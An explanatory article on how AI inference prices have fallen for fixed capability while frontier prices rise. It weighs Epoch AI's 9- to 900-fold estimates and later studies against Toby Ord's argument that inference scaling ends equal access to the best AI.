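# Epoch AI's data on falling but uneven inference prices, and what they mean for equal access to AI

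## Ord's claim that equal access to the best AI is over

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce an answer. AI companies charge for it, so its price affects who can use which models. Two accounts of that price, published about a month apart in early 2025, seem to conflict, but both can be right. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argued that the period in which everyone could buy the same best AI for about a dollar a day had ended.

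Companies measure the use of language models in tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of one. A customer whose software calls a model directly pays an API price, usually quoted per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The bill for an answer depends on both the rate and the number of tokens, which varies widely.

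It varies most with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. When OpenAI announced o1, its first such model, in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's score in a hard mathematics competition rose as it used more computation on each problem. Getting better answers by using more computation each time a model runs is called inference scaling. OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's horizontal axis, but Ord read it as showing that a hundred times more computation per problem raised the score from around 20% to around 80%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) reports his reading with some caution.

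On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord explained the difference between training and inference by comparing the model to an employee. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is like sending the employee through school and university. Inference scaling is like giving that employee 100 or 1,000 minutes to write a report instead of 10.

### Why each user pays

Ord made his argument in Forethought's February 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Up to GPT-4, companies had improved their models mainly by using more computation for pre-training. Press reports then suggested that this was bringing smaller gains, and o1 offered another way to use the computation. Ord asked what would change if most of the growth in computation went into inference for customers.

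The main change is in who bears the cost, and the appendix to the essay has the arithmetic for it. Let *N* be the number of parameters in the model (the numbers that training adjusts), *D* the number of tokens it trains on, *d* the number of answers it gives over its lifetime and *I* the number of tokens per answer. Leaving aside the later stages of training, the total computation is roughly

*ND* + *dNI*

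Dividing by *d* gives the computation behind a single answer, *ND/d* + *NI*. The first term is that answer's share of pre-training, which shrinks as the number of answers grows. The second is the computation used to run the model for that answer, which stays the same however many customers there are. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-class model are a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. On those figures, the two terms are equal at ten billion answers, and at a trillion answers the first is a hundredth of the second. If a company makes each answer a hundred times longer, the second term grows a hundredfold, and adding customers doesn't reduce it.

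Ten times as much pre-training normally means about three times as many parameters, so every answer the larger model gives, easy or hard, costs about three times as much to produce. But spending on inference can vary from one question to the next. In Ord's example, a user spends a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on anything more intuitive.

If more computation per question gives better answers, and each user pays for that computation, then users with more money can buy better answers. Ord expects this advantage to be largest on tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming, and on work that takes people a long time. Paying more should help very little on questions that need little thought.

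Ord based his claim on a single new price from OpenAI. The company had been selling access to its best system for $20 a month, and it added a price tier ten times as expensive for the version that used the most inference. Ord wrote that inference scaling "ends" a period when access to AI was like Andy Warhol's description of Coca-Cola: the President and Liz Taylor drink the same Coke as everybody else, and "no amount of money can get you a better coke".

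One company's price list is weak evidence that equal access to the best AI is over. It shows that OpenAI thought some customers would pay ten times more, but not how much better their answers were. Ord's argument about costs is stronger because it applies to any company that improves its product by spending more on each answer. It depends, however, on companies taking that approach. Ord's essay gives equal space to a second possibility, in which companies use costly inference during training, for instance to produce better training data, and then sell a model that is more capable without running for longer. All users would then share the expense again, and the reason for unequal access would largely disappear. Ord later took a position between the two in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He expected companies to keep using a mixture of pre-training, further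 training and inference, but thought the growing use of inference would limit people's ability to afford the results.

### Whether dearer tiers pay

How far the tiers spread depends on how many people will buy them. Ord described two cases to 80,000 Hours. In one, fewer than a tenth of customers accept a tenfold price rise, and fewer than a tenth of those accept a second. In the other, a fifth accept each tenfold rise.

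Suppose a million people pay $20 a month, which brings in $20 million. If 5% of them move up to a $200 tier, that tier brings in $10 million, and if 5% of those move up to $2,000, the top tier brings in $5 million. If 20% move up each time instead, the two higher tiers bring in $40 million and $80 million. When fewer than 10% move up, Ord said, each tier earns less than the one below it, and inference scaling may fail to pay for the chips needed for further progress. When more than 10% do, the most expensive tiers become the largest source of income.

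Ord did not say which case he thought more likely. If few people accept the higher prices, companies have little reason to keep adding tiers, and the gap between the best and ordinary products may stay small. If a fifth accept, companies have a strong reason to reserve their most expensive computation for the people who pay most. But these calculations cover only revenue. A tier that costs ten times as much also uses more computation, so a company could increase its revenue and still make little profit.

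### The limits Ord sets

Ord accepts that a costly capability can become cheaper. In the interview, he imagined a system that does human-level work for $10,000 an hour, then drops every few months to $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with new groups of users starting to use it at each price. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that costs might fall nearly tenfold a year, which would bring $10,000 down to about $10 in three years.

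Ord accepted that prices were falling but doubted that this would last. The reductions "will eventually hit a floor", he said, and nobody knows where. Prices could stall while the system was still too expensive for almost every task, and lowering them further might then take a real breakthrough. Ord (2025) had already written in April of that year that many people had told him the extreme cost of o3, the successor to o1, would soon come down, and that it had instead gone up tenfold. He was referring to the estimated cost per task of o3's cheaper setting on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, which had gone from $20 to $200. That change corrected the estimate for the original system, so it shows how uncertain the early cost figures were but is little evidence of which way prices were moving.

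Ord told 80,000 Hours that his claim applied only to "the next couple of years". In the longer run, he said, access could be very unequal or very equal, depending on what people choose to build.

Ord's greatest worry is that a company will keep a model to itself rather than sell it, and use, say, a million times the usual inference on work that matters to it, or that the government of the country where it is based will want to do the same. Outsiders might never notice, since one such user would need only as much computation as a million ordinary ones. When everyone could buy the leading system, the public knew roughly what the companies' own staff had, or could expect to have it within a few months. Many existing rules apply only once a model is released, so Ord wants governments to make companies disclose what their unreleased models can do. Price data cannot show this kind of inequality,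 because companies don't sell access to these models.

### The October 2025 version

In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a revised version of the essay, Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), in which several claims are weaker. In February Ord wrote that inference scaling would reduce the importance of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the value of keeping a model's parameters secret. In October he wrote that it would reduce both "somewhat", and added that some kinds of misuse could become easier, because a person who needs only a few very good answers can afford a lot of inference for each. He also no longer wrote that inference scaling was "breaking" the rules that single out powerful models by the computation used to train them, only that it complicates them.

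Ord's claim about access, by contrast, became stronger between February and October. In the February text, he wrote that users with more money "will likely" be able to turn it into better answers. In the October text, he says that they can, and he declares the era of "the same or similar AI services" over, though he opens the section more cautiously by saying that inference scaling "may create new forms of inequality". He dropped the Coca-Cola comparison and the dollar a day, and his only example is still OpenAI's tenfold tier.

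### Price as a political question

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, used the same Warhol line in *The Politics of Inference Scaling* at about the same time, before OpenAI had released o3. He was concerned about how a wider range of prices would affect public debate. He argued that as long as $20 bought the best assistance in the world, AI avoided the disputes over fair distribution that surround other technologies whose first versions are very expensive. People could always spend more on API tokens, but most gained little from it. Then prices spread out, to hundreds of dollars for a monthly subscription and thousands for a benchmark result.

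Leicht was unsure whether this amounted to a serious inequality. That depended on how far the affordable models lagged behind, and small, cheap versions might catch up quickly. He thought the answer hardly mattered politically, because the prices alone would support a story about a rich few using powerful AI on gigantic clusters to take away other people's jobs. He expected groups that stood to lose from automation to tell that story, and he advised AI safety campaigners to resist joining in. He also foresaw calls for the state to provide what the market had priced out of reach, an idea he disliked. All this was a forecast, and he offered no polling or voting data for it. But he recognized that people can object to a gap in access even while the cheaper product improves every month, which cost figures don't show.

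By May 2026, when Leicht wrote *Cut Off*, he was more certain about the gap itself. Anthropic had restricted Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, to a small group of companies. Price had become one barrier among several, alongside security restrictions, a shortage of computing power and the US government's interest in who gets access. Leicht also disputed the usual reassurance about falling costs, writing that greater efficiency might make abilities like those of Mythos very cheap within a year, but that this does not mean "that Mythos 2 will be cheaper than Mythos".

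### Fixed-capability cost and frontier price

Leicht's sentence refers to two prices. The fixed-capability cost is the least it costs on a given date to reach a set level of performance. The frontier price is what it costs on that date to use the most capable AI on sale.

Epoch AI's data show how quickly the price of a fixed level of capability can fall. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, scored 53% on the same questions for $0.12 per million tokens, about a three-hundredth of the price. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* forecasts this kind of price when it concludes that any capability existing today will soon be very cheap if the trends hold. Ord's claim is about the price of frontier models, so cheap access to GPT-4's level in 2024 neither supports nor refutes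 it.

The fixed-capability cost and the frontier price can move in opposite directions because the first follows one level of performance over time, while the second resets whenever a better system goes on sale. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens models used on benchmark tests by the price per token. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The cost of running the frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and used more tokens in reasoning, which outweighed the fall in the price per token.

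Replying to Ord in February 2026, Epoch AI agreed that the cost of inference does not shrink as the number of users grows, but argued that the burden is temporary. It gave the example of a task that AI can first do for $50,000. If costs keep falling at the fast end of Epoch AI's estimate, the same task costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. For comparison, the right-hand column below adds the price of each year's new best system, assuming that price triples annually, the slowest rise that Gundlach and colleagues found.

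| | Cost of the original capability | Price of the newest capability |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| One year later | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| Two years later | $500 | $450,000 |

Epoch AI expects that after two years a buyer with $500 can afford what once cost $50,000. But the best system on sale costs 900 times what that buyer can pay.

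## What Epoch AI measured in March 2025

The range of 9- to 900-fold yearly price declines comes from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, a short analysis that Epoch AI published in March 2025. Its price data run from November 2021, when GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens, to February 2025. They show the cost of a fixed level of capability, not the price of frontier models.

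### From price lists to an annual rate

Epoch AI used six benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, GPQA Diamond tests PhD-level science, and HumanEval tests coding. MATH-500 and the harder MATH level 5 test mathematics. Chatbot Arena uses human judges instead of an answer key. They compare the replies of two chatbots, and each model gets an Elo rating from its wins and losses, as a chess player does.

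Most of the prices and scores came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, and Epoch AI filled the gaps from its own database and other published results. Epoch AI gave each model a single price by averaging its input and output prices, with the input price weighted three times as heavily, so a model that costs $1 for input and $5 for output has a price of $2. It used the developer's own price where there was one. For open-weight models that many firms host, such as Meta's Llama, it took the median across providers. Each price change counted as a new entry, so GPT-3 appears at $60 in November 2021 and again at $20 in September 2022.

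Whenever a model beat all earlier models on a benchmark, Epoch AI treated its score as a performance milestone and tracked the price of that level of performance. Each milestone is a score on one test, so it doesn't rank models in general. For example, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo set a milestone of 71% on HumanEval, above the original GPT-4's 67%, although GPT-4 scores far higher on MMLU.

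For each milestone, Epoch AI went through the models by release date. It kept a model if it scored at or above the milestone and cost less than every earlier model that did. To these successive cheapest models it fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(price) = *a* − *bt*

Here *t* is the date in years, and the price falls by a factor of *e*^*b* each year. This logarithmic line fitted the data much better than an ordinary straight line, which assumes that the price falls by the same number of dollars each year. Epoch AI reported a trend only where it had at least four data points.

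That left 21 trends, in which prices fell by a median factor of 50 per year. When Epoch AI refitted the trends using only data from January 2024 onward, the median rose to a factor of 200 per year.

### GPT-4's level on science questions

The best-known of these trends is the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4 scored 33%. Six models set a new lowest price at that level. The last column below shows the fitted line's price at each date.

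| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

Comparing the first price with the last is the simplest way to get an annual rate. The price fell by a factor of 312.5 in 640 days, or about 26 per year (312.5^(365/640)). The same calculation with the fitted prices, $53.03 and $0.08, gives about 40, the figure Epoch AI published.

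The two rates differ because the first leaves out the four models in the middle. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large cost three to four times the fitted line's price for their dates, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash cost well under half of it. These high early prices and low later ones make the line steeper, so it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

The price dropped from $6 to $0.13 in eleven weeks in the spring of 2024, then fell by only one more cent over the next seven months, so neither rate describes what a customer would have seen. The starting point is also slightly uncertain because Epoch AI had no GPQA Diamond result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It assumed this version would have scored the same as the June version, which had performed similarly on many other tests.

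### Where the unevenness lies

Anyone can recompute all 21 rates of price decline from the published table of fitted prices. The rates depend much more clearly on which milestone each trend follows than on the task, although the title of the analysis attributes the uneven fall to differences between tasks. The table below groups the rates by the model that set the milestone.

| Model that set the milestone | Released | Number of trends | Slowest fall per year | Fastest fall per year |
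|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2021 to June 2023 | 6 | 9 times | 18 times |
| GPT-4 | March to June 2023 | 5 | 16 times | 75 times |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 5 | 36 times | 245 times |
| GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | May to June 2024 | 5 | 180 times | 870 times |

Every trend in the last row is at least ten times as fast as any in the first. A single benchmark can have rates near both ends of the range. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of about 40 a year at GPT-4's level, 47 at GPT-4 Turbo's, 870 at GPT-4o's and 250 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Epoch AI rounds the 870, the highest rate it found, to 900. Gundlach and colleagues later found a similar pattern within this test, with prices falling by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7 for the lowest.

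The trend at GPT-4o's level is based on four models over seven months. GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet $6 in June, a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro $2.19 in September and Phi 4 $0.12 in December. The price fell about 60-fold, and the 900-fold figure is what the drop would be if the price kept falling at the same pace for a full year. The largest drop in the table, from $60 to $0.07 for GPT-3's level on MMLU, was about 860-fold and took nearly three years.

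Most of the fall at GPT-4o's level also depends on one model, Phi 4, which scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, the same as GPT-4o. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own scores on this test at around 3 percentage points, and 33 of its results differed from those of Artificial Analysis by 2.9 points on average. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, it would have dropped out of the trend. The next models in the table to reach a new low price at this level are DeepSeek-V3, at $0.48 two weeks later, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.18 in February 2025. A line through those two and the first three models falls by a factor of about 150 a year, so the trend would have been several times slower. The top of the whole range would have dropped only to a factor of about 700 a year, the rate at GPT-4o's level on both sets of mathematics problems.

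Comparing the same milestone across benchmarks is a fairer test of whether prices fall at different rates for different tasks. GPT-4 Turbo set a milestone on five of the six benchmarks, each time at $15 in November 2023. The fitted rates of price decline from that point range from 36 times a year on MMLU to 245 times a year on Chatbot Arena. Yet by February 2025 the cheapest model at GPT-4 Turbo's level cost between $0.12 and $0.18 on all five benchmarks, so prices had fallen by similar amounts over the whole period.

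The fitted rates differ widely because prices fell at different times, though they ended at nearly the same level. On both GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, the trend begins with GPT-4 Turbo at $15 and ends with Phi 4 at $0.12 thirteen months later, but the fitted rate is 47 times a year on GPQA Diamond and about 175 on MATH-500. A model costing $0.26 matched GPT-4 Turbo on MATH-500's mathematics problems in July 2024, while the lowest price for matching it on GPQA Diamond's science questions was still $2.19 in the autumn. On Chatbot Arena, the price reached $0.13 in September 2024 and then stopped falling. The method includes only dates on which the price reached a new low, so the later months without a cut did not slow the measured rate.

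"Unequally across tasks" is therefore true in a limited sense. Customers with mathematics problems could get GPT-4 Turbo's level of performance cheaply about five months before customers with science questions could. But the data don't support the title's suggestion that prices fall 9-fold a year for some kinds of work and 900-fold for others, because most of that range comes from comparing old milestones, tracked over two or three years, with new ones tracked for a few months in 2024.

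Epoch AI noted that the fastest trends all began after January 2024, and that dropping the earlier data raised the rates even for milestones that models had reached before then. It concluded that price falls had recently accelerated across the board, but warned that it was "less clear" the fastest ones would persist. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found with later data that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a level, which could also help explain the high rates at new milestones. Both effects could have contributed in 2024. Either way, a rate measured over a milestone's first seven months is a poor guide to the rate in its second year.

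### Whether the cheap model is really as good

All these rates are based on the assumption that two models with the same score are equally useful, which Epoch AI had doubts about. Benchmarks leave out some of what customers want from a model, such as speed. Developers may also train on test questions by accident, or tailor training to what they know about a test, which raises the score without making the model better at anything else. Epoch AI thought this had become more common since 2024, the same period in which measured prices fell fastest.

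One model in its data, Phi 4, fits this worry. It provides the final, lowest price in 9 of the 21 trends, all of them on science, mathematics or coding tests. It beat GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA Diamond by 53% to 50% and on MATH-500 by 81% to 74%, but ranked below it in Chatbot Arena, where people judged the replies. This doesn't prove that Phi 4 was overfitted, since a small model can be truly strong at mathematics and weak in conversation, and human judges also reward style. Still, a customer who replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Phi 4 for general use would probably have noticed a difference, even though Phi 4 counts as at least equal in the price data.

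Epoch AI returned to the problem in 2026, writing that distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the fast falls in cost might partly be an artifact of measuring capability this way. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, which fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly by half. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points but hardly changed the ranking of the models, so a test can rank models correctly and still give a misleading rate of price decline.

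Models missing from the dataset are a smaller concern. A cheaper model that was left out would change the trend, but Epoch AI thought this unlikely to matter much because the cheapest model at a given performance level tends to be well known.

Epoch AI also didn't fully explain why prices fell. It mentioned smaller models and more cost-effective hardware as known reasons but didn't estimate how much either contributed. Lower profit margins might account for part of the fall, though Epoch AI found no clear evidence of that. The cause matters for any forecast because a company can cut its margin only until it is selling at cost, while smaller models and better chips could keep lowering the cost itself.

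### The missing reasoning models

Price per token is a good measure of what customers pay only if models use similar numbers of tokens. Epoch AI checked this with its own benchmark runs, for which it had token counts. It estimated six trends in the total cost of running a test, which were broadly similar to the trends in price per token. The widest gap was at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of the test fell by a factor of 200 per year and the price per token by a factor of 400. If both figures describe the same models, the number of tokens per question was doubling each year.

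The figure of 400 doesn't match the rate of about 250 that the main table implies for the same milestone. The published code, Epoch AI's *Trends in LLM inference efficiency on downstream benchmarks*, runs the check as a separate analysis with its own list of cheapest models, which may explain the difference. The mismatch is another sign of how much these rates depend on the set of models.

Epoch AI made this check on ordinary models and left reasoning models out of the price trends, because they write so many more tokens that comparing them with other models on price per token would be misleading. For example, if a model priced at $5 per million tokens answered a question in 1,000 tokens, the answer would cost half a cent. If a reasoning model priced at $1 per million tokens used 20,000 tokens, its answer would cost two cents, even though its price per token is a fifth as high.

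Excluding reasoning models was sensible for a study of token prices, but Ord's argument is about those models, since they are the main way companies sell extra computation per answer. A falling price per token makes each unit of that computation cheaper, but it doesn't measure how many units the best answer needs. The newest milestones in the data date from June 2024, three months before OpenAI announced o1. All 21 trends therefore track performance levels that models reached while, by Ord's account, anyone with $20 a month could use the best AI available.

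## Whether the fall in prices holds for reasoning models

Providers charge for the reasoning a model writes out as well as for its answer, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on twelve tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to use, up to 28 times as much. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more across all the tasks. If both models had a similar mix of input and output, Gemini must have used about seven times as many tokens (1.38 ÷ 0.2).

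The better measure is the cost of all the tokens a model uses on a whole task or benchmark run. Averaging over many questions also helps because the length of a model's reasoning is erratic. When Chen, Zou and colleagues gave the same model the same question several times, the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

Failed attempts cost money too, so Erol and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called cost-of-pass. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes it as combining a model's success at a task with the cost of running it. If an attempt costs 10 cents and the model succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs 40 cents on average.

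### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

Gundlach and colleagues took their token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs and their prices from old copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages, using the cheapest provider each time. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. Epoch AI had fitted a separate line to each milestone, but they fitted one equation to each benchmark:

log(cost of the benchmark run) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ logit(score) + *β*₂*t*

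Logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and *t* is the date in years. The *β*₁ term allows for better models costing more, so at a constant score the cost falls by a factor of *e*^(−*β*₂) a year. The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer would rarely choose it.

| Benchmark | Fall per year, main estimate | 90% interval | Fall per year, all models |
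|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the software repair data, with only 13 points in the main estimate, can't rule out that costs stayed flat or went up. The other two rows are firmer and show a large fall in the cost of a given score, including the cost of reasoning tokens.

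Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are far below Epoch AI's 9- to 900-fold range of March 2025. They counted the extra tokens that recent models use, left out the years before April 2024, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The argument about the early years is doubtful, because Epoch AI's 900-fold trend ran from May to December 2024, entirely within the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The token counts and the larger sample are more likely explanations.

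According to Gundlach and colleagues, Erol and colleagues found that the cost-of-pass fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on the MATH-500 mathematics test but only 3.23 on the harder AIME 2024. The 3.23 is also much lower than the 11.7 in the table, although both figures are for AIME problems. The two groups used different sets of problems and measures of cost, and Erol and colleagues' work came out in the spring of 2025, before the cheaper reasoning models of the following months.

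Costs fell faster on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it after feedback. The cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a 64-fold fall each year. Other ways of fitting the same data give halving times between 1.7 and 2.4 months, or yearly falls of roughly 33-fold to 146-fold. The costs come from running both old and new models in the summer of 2025. Some open-weight models may have been more expensive when they first came out, which would make the early fall look too steep.

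### Epoch AI's September 2026 report

Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, priced whole answers on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They found that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. That is about a 13-fold fall each year, since about 8% of the original cost remains after four quarters (0.53⁴).

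A reasoning model has no single cost or score, because a customer can set it to think briefly or at length. Zhu reports that Emberson and Roodman compared reasoning settings and token budgets as well as models. Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the report, explains that each model gets a curve showing how its score rises with spending, and that overlaying the curves shows the cheapest way to reach any score at a given date. The cost therefore includes the reasoning a model writes out, and a strong model on its lowest setting may be the cheapest way to get a middling score. Epoch AI's March 2025 method missed such cases because it gave every model one price and one score.

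The rates below come from Roodman and Bye's summary of the report.

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 47% | 13 times |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 times |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10 times |
| When a model has just reached the score | 66% | 75 times |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7 times |

How fast prices fall depends modestly on the type of task and very heavily on how long ago a model first reached the score. The 13-fold average is therefore a poor guide for a capability that has just appeared or one that is two years old. If the decline slows evenly between the last two rows of the table, a result that costs $100 at first costs about $2.70 after a year and 29 cents after two.

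Summaries of the report disagree about the period it covers. Roodman and Bye say prices fell 13-fold a year "over the past five years", but their benchmark measurements cover only three. For the earlier period, back to OpenAI's full release of GPT-3 in November 2021, they rely on what they call coarser evidence. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) likewise says the data start in 2023 and describes the earlier figures as estimates and extrapolations. The finding for reasoning models can't go back five years, since OpenAI announced the first of them only in September 2024.

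The price in the report's best-known example fell much faster than its average rate. At the end of January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question. A little under 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold drop, or about 80-fold a year. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen 47-fold in 18 months, to about $0.006, or about 15 times what Luna cost.

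Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3 and say that OpenAI released it on 31 January 2025, but Epoch AI's own table of models lists o3's release date as 16 April. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, on 31 January, so the example almost certainly refers to o3-mini. If so, it compares two budget models, and the 30 cents is not the price of OpenAI's most capable system.

Costs also fall in jumps. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, they changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot. Because of these jumps, estimates of the fall are sensitive to their end date. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's blog post from August 2026, puts the fall over the previous year at about 30-fold, using Artificial Analysis's figures for cost per task,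 but one year is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

Roodman and Bye consider their numbers "reasonably representative of reality" but not exact. Huxiu also treats the 47% figure as a central value, because other models and statistical choices give different rates.

Zhu's index falls far more slowly. In the November 2026 version, quality-adjusted prices per token fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40% a year, between January 2025 and July 2026. Estimates using other benchmarks and treatments of measurement error ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. Much of the gap arises because Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu tracks the whole range of models on sale. Zhu also measures prices per token, so the index excludes savings from shorter answers.

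The index shows that the fall mainly benefits customers who switch to newer models. When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, their prices dropped by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. A company that built its software around one model and kept it would have saved very little, however fast the cheapest alternative improved.

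Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, and could not establish that prices had fallen after adjusting for quality. This is weak evidence against the 13-fold figure, because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to all the earlier months, and the data included only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. Zhu concludes that the data cannot be used to test the report's result.

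### Ord and Denain on reinforcement learning

Ord's concern would still apply even if prices fell 13-fold every year, as long as each new capability cost more when it first appeared. He thinks this is likely because companies now train their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. In Tremlett and Ord's thread, a summary of Ord's posts describes reinforcement learning as scaling much worse than either pre-training or inference, and attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to the extra computation that models use each time they run.

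Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 and divided the argument into two claims. The first is that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which cost money with every answer. The second is that reinforcement learning on its own brings little improvement for what it costs, so companies can't easily use more of it to avoid the cost of longer outputs.

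Ord based his figure for the poor returns to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o1 announcement, which also charted the effect of training. On his reading, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score only from around 33% to around 66%, about half the rise from 20% to 80% that he had found for inference. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take two successive hundredfold increases in training, or 10,000 times as much. Using the rounded scores directly gives about 4,000, so the estimate is rough. Ord's comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5 were broadly consistent with it.

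Denain agreed that if a model can solve a task at all with more inference, this often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. He also agreed that reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps. He was more sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure, because the unnumbered chart has few points and a better training method can change the slope. In one set of experiments, an improved method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training budget.

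Denain disagreed mainly about how long the costs last. o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, needed about 43 million output tokens on its high setting to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million on its low setting to reach about the same score. Denain estimated that the cost had fallen roughly threefold over those eight months, after allowing for the difference in token prices.

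The number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly nine, so each token must have cost almost three times as much. Anyone looking only at the price per token would have concluded that this level of mathematics was getting more expensive.

A threefold cut in eight months is about fivefold a year, the slow end of the fivefold to tenfold range that Denain gives for AI in general. At that rate, the $50,000 task in his example would cost $2,000 after two years, compared with $500 at the tenfold rate. The FrontierMath comparison also covers only one pair of models at one score, on a benchmark where costs moved in jumps. It supports his claim that the burden shrinks, but is weak evidence of how quickly.

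Denain did not rely on the March 2025 figures. In a footnote he wrote that they are not "ideal evidence here" because they leave out reasoning models and tasks that benefit from longer outputs, and are probably unusually vulnerable to leaked test questions and training aimed at benchmarks. The later estimates address the first problem by including the cost of a model's reasoning as well as its answer, but they still depend on benchmarks.

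Ord doubts that the recent gains from reinforcement learning can last, so he expects companies to mix several methods. If they return partly to pre-training, the price of new capabilities may rise more slowly than it did in 2025. If they instead keep finding gains in longer outputs, the fall in costs that Denain describes will apply to each capability only after its first buyers have paid the high price.

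### Why a given level gets cheaper

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI (2026) found that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If computing costs fell in proportion, the price of an answer would fall by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The rest of a 13-fold fall, a factor of almost 9, must have other causes.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate technical progress from competition by looking at open-weight models, because competition to host these should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The cost of reaching a given score with an open-weight model fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. Dividing out cheaper hardware leaves a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress. They use the term to include better training data and distillation as well as more efficient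 designs.

With closed models included, the rate on GPQA Diamond hardly changed, at 5.3, but the rate on AIME rose to 11.7. Greater competition among companies with closed models could explain the difference. However, the intervals are wide, and closed models may also have improved faster for technical reasons.

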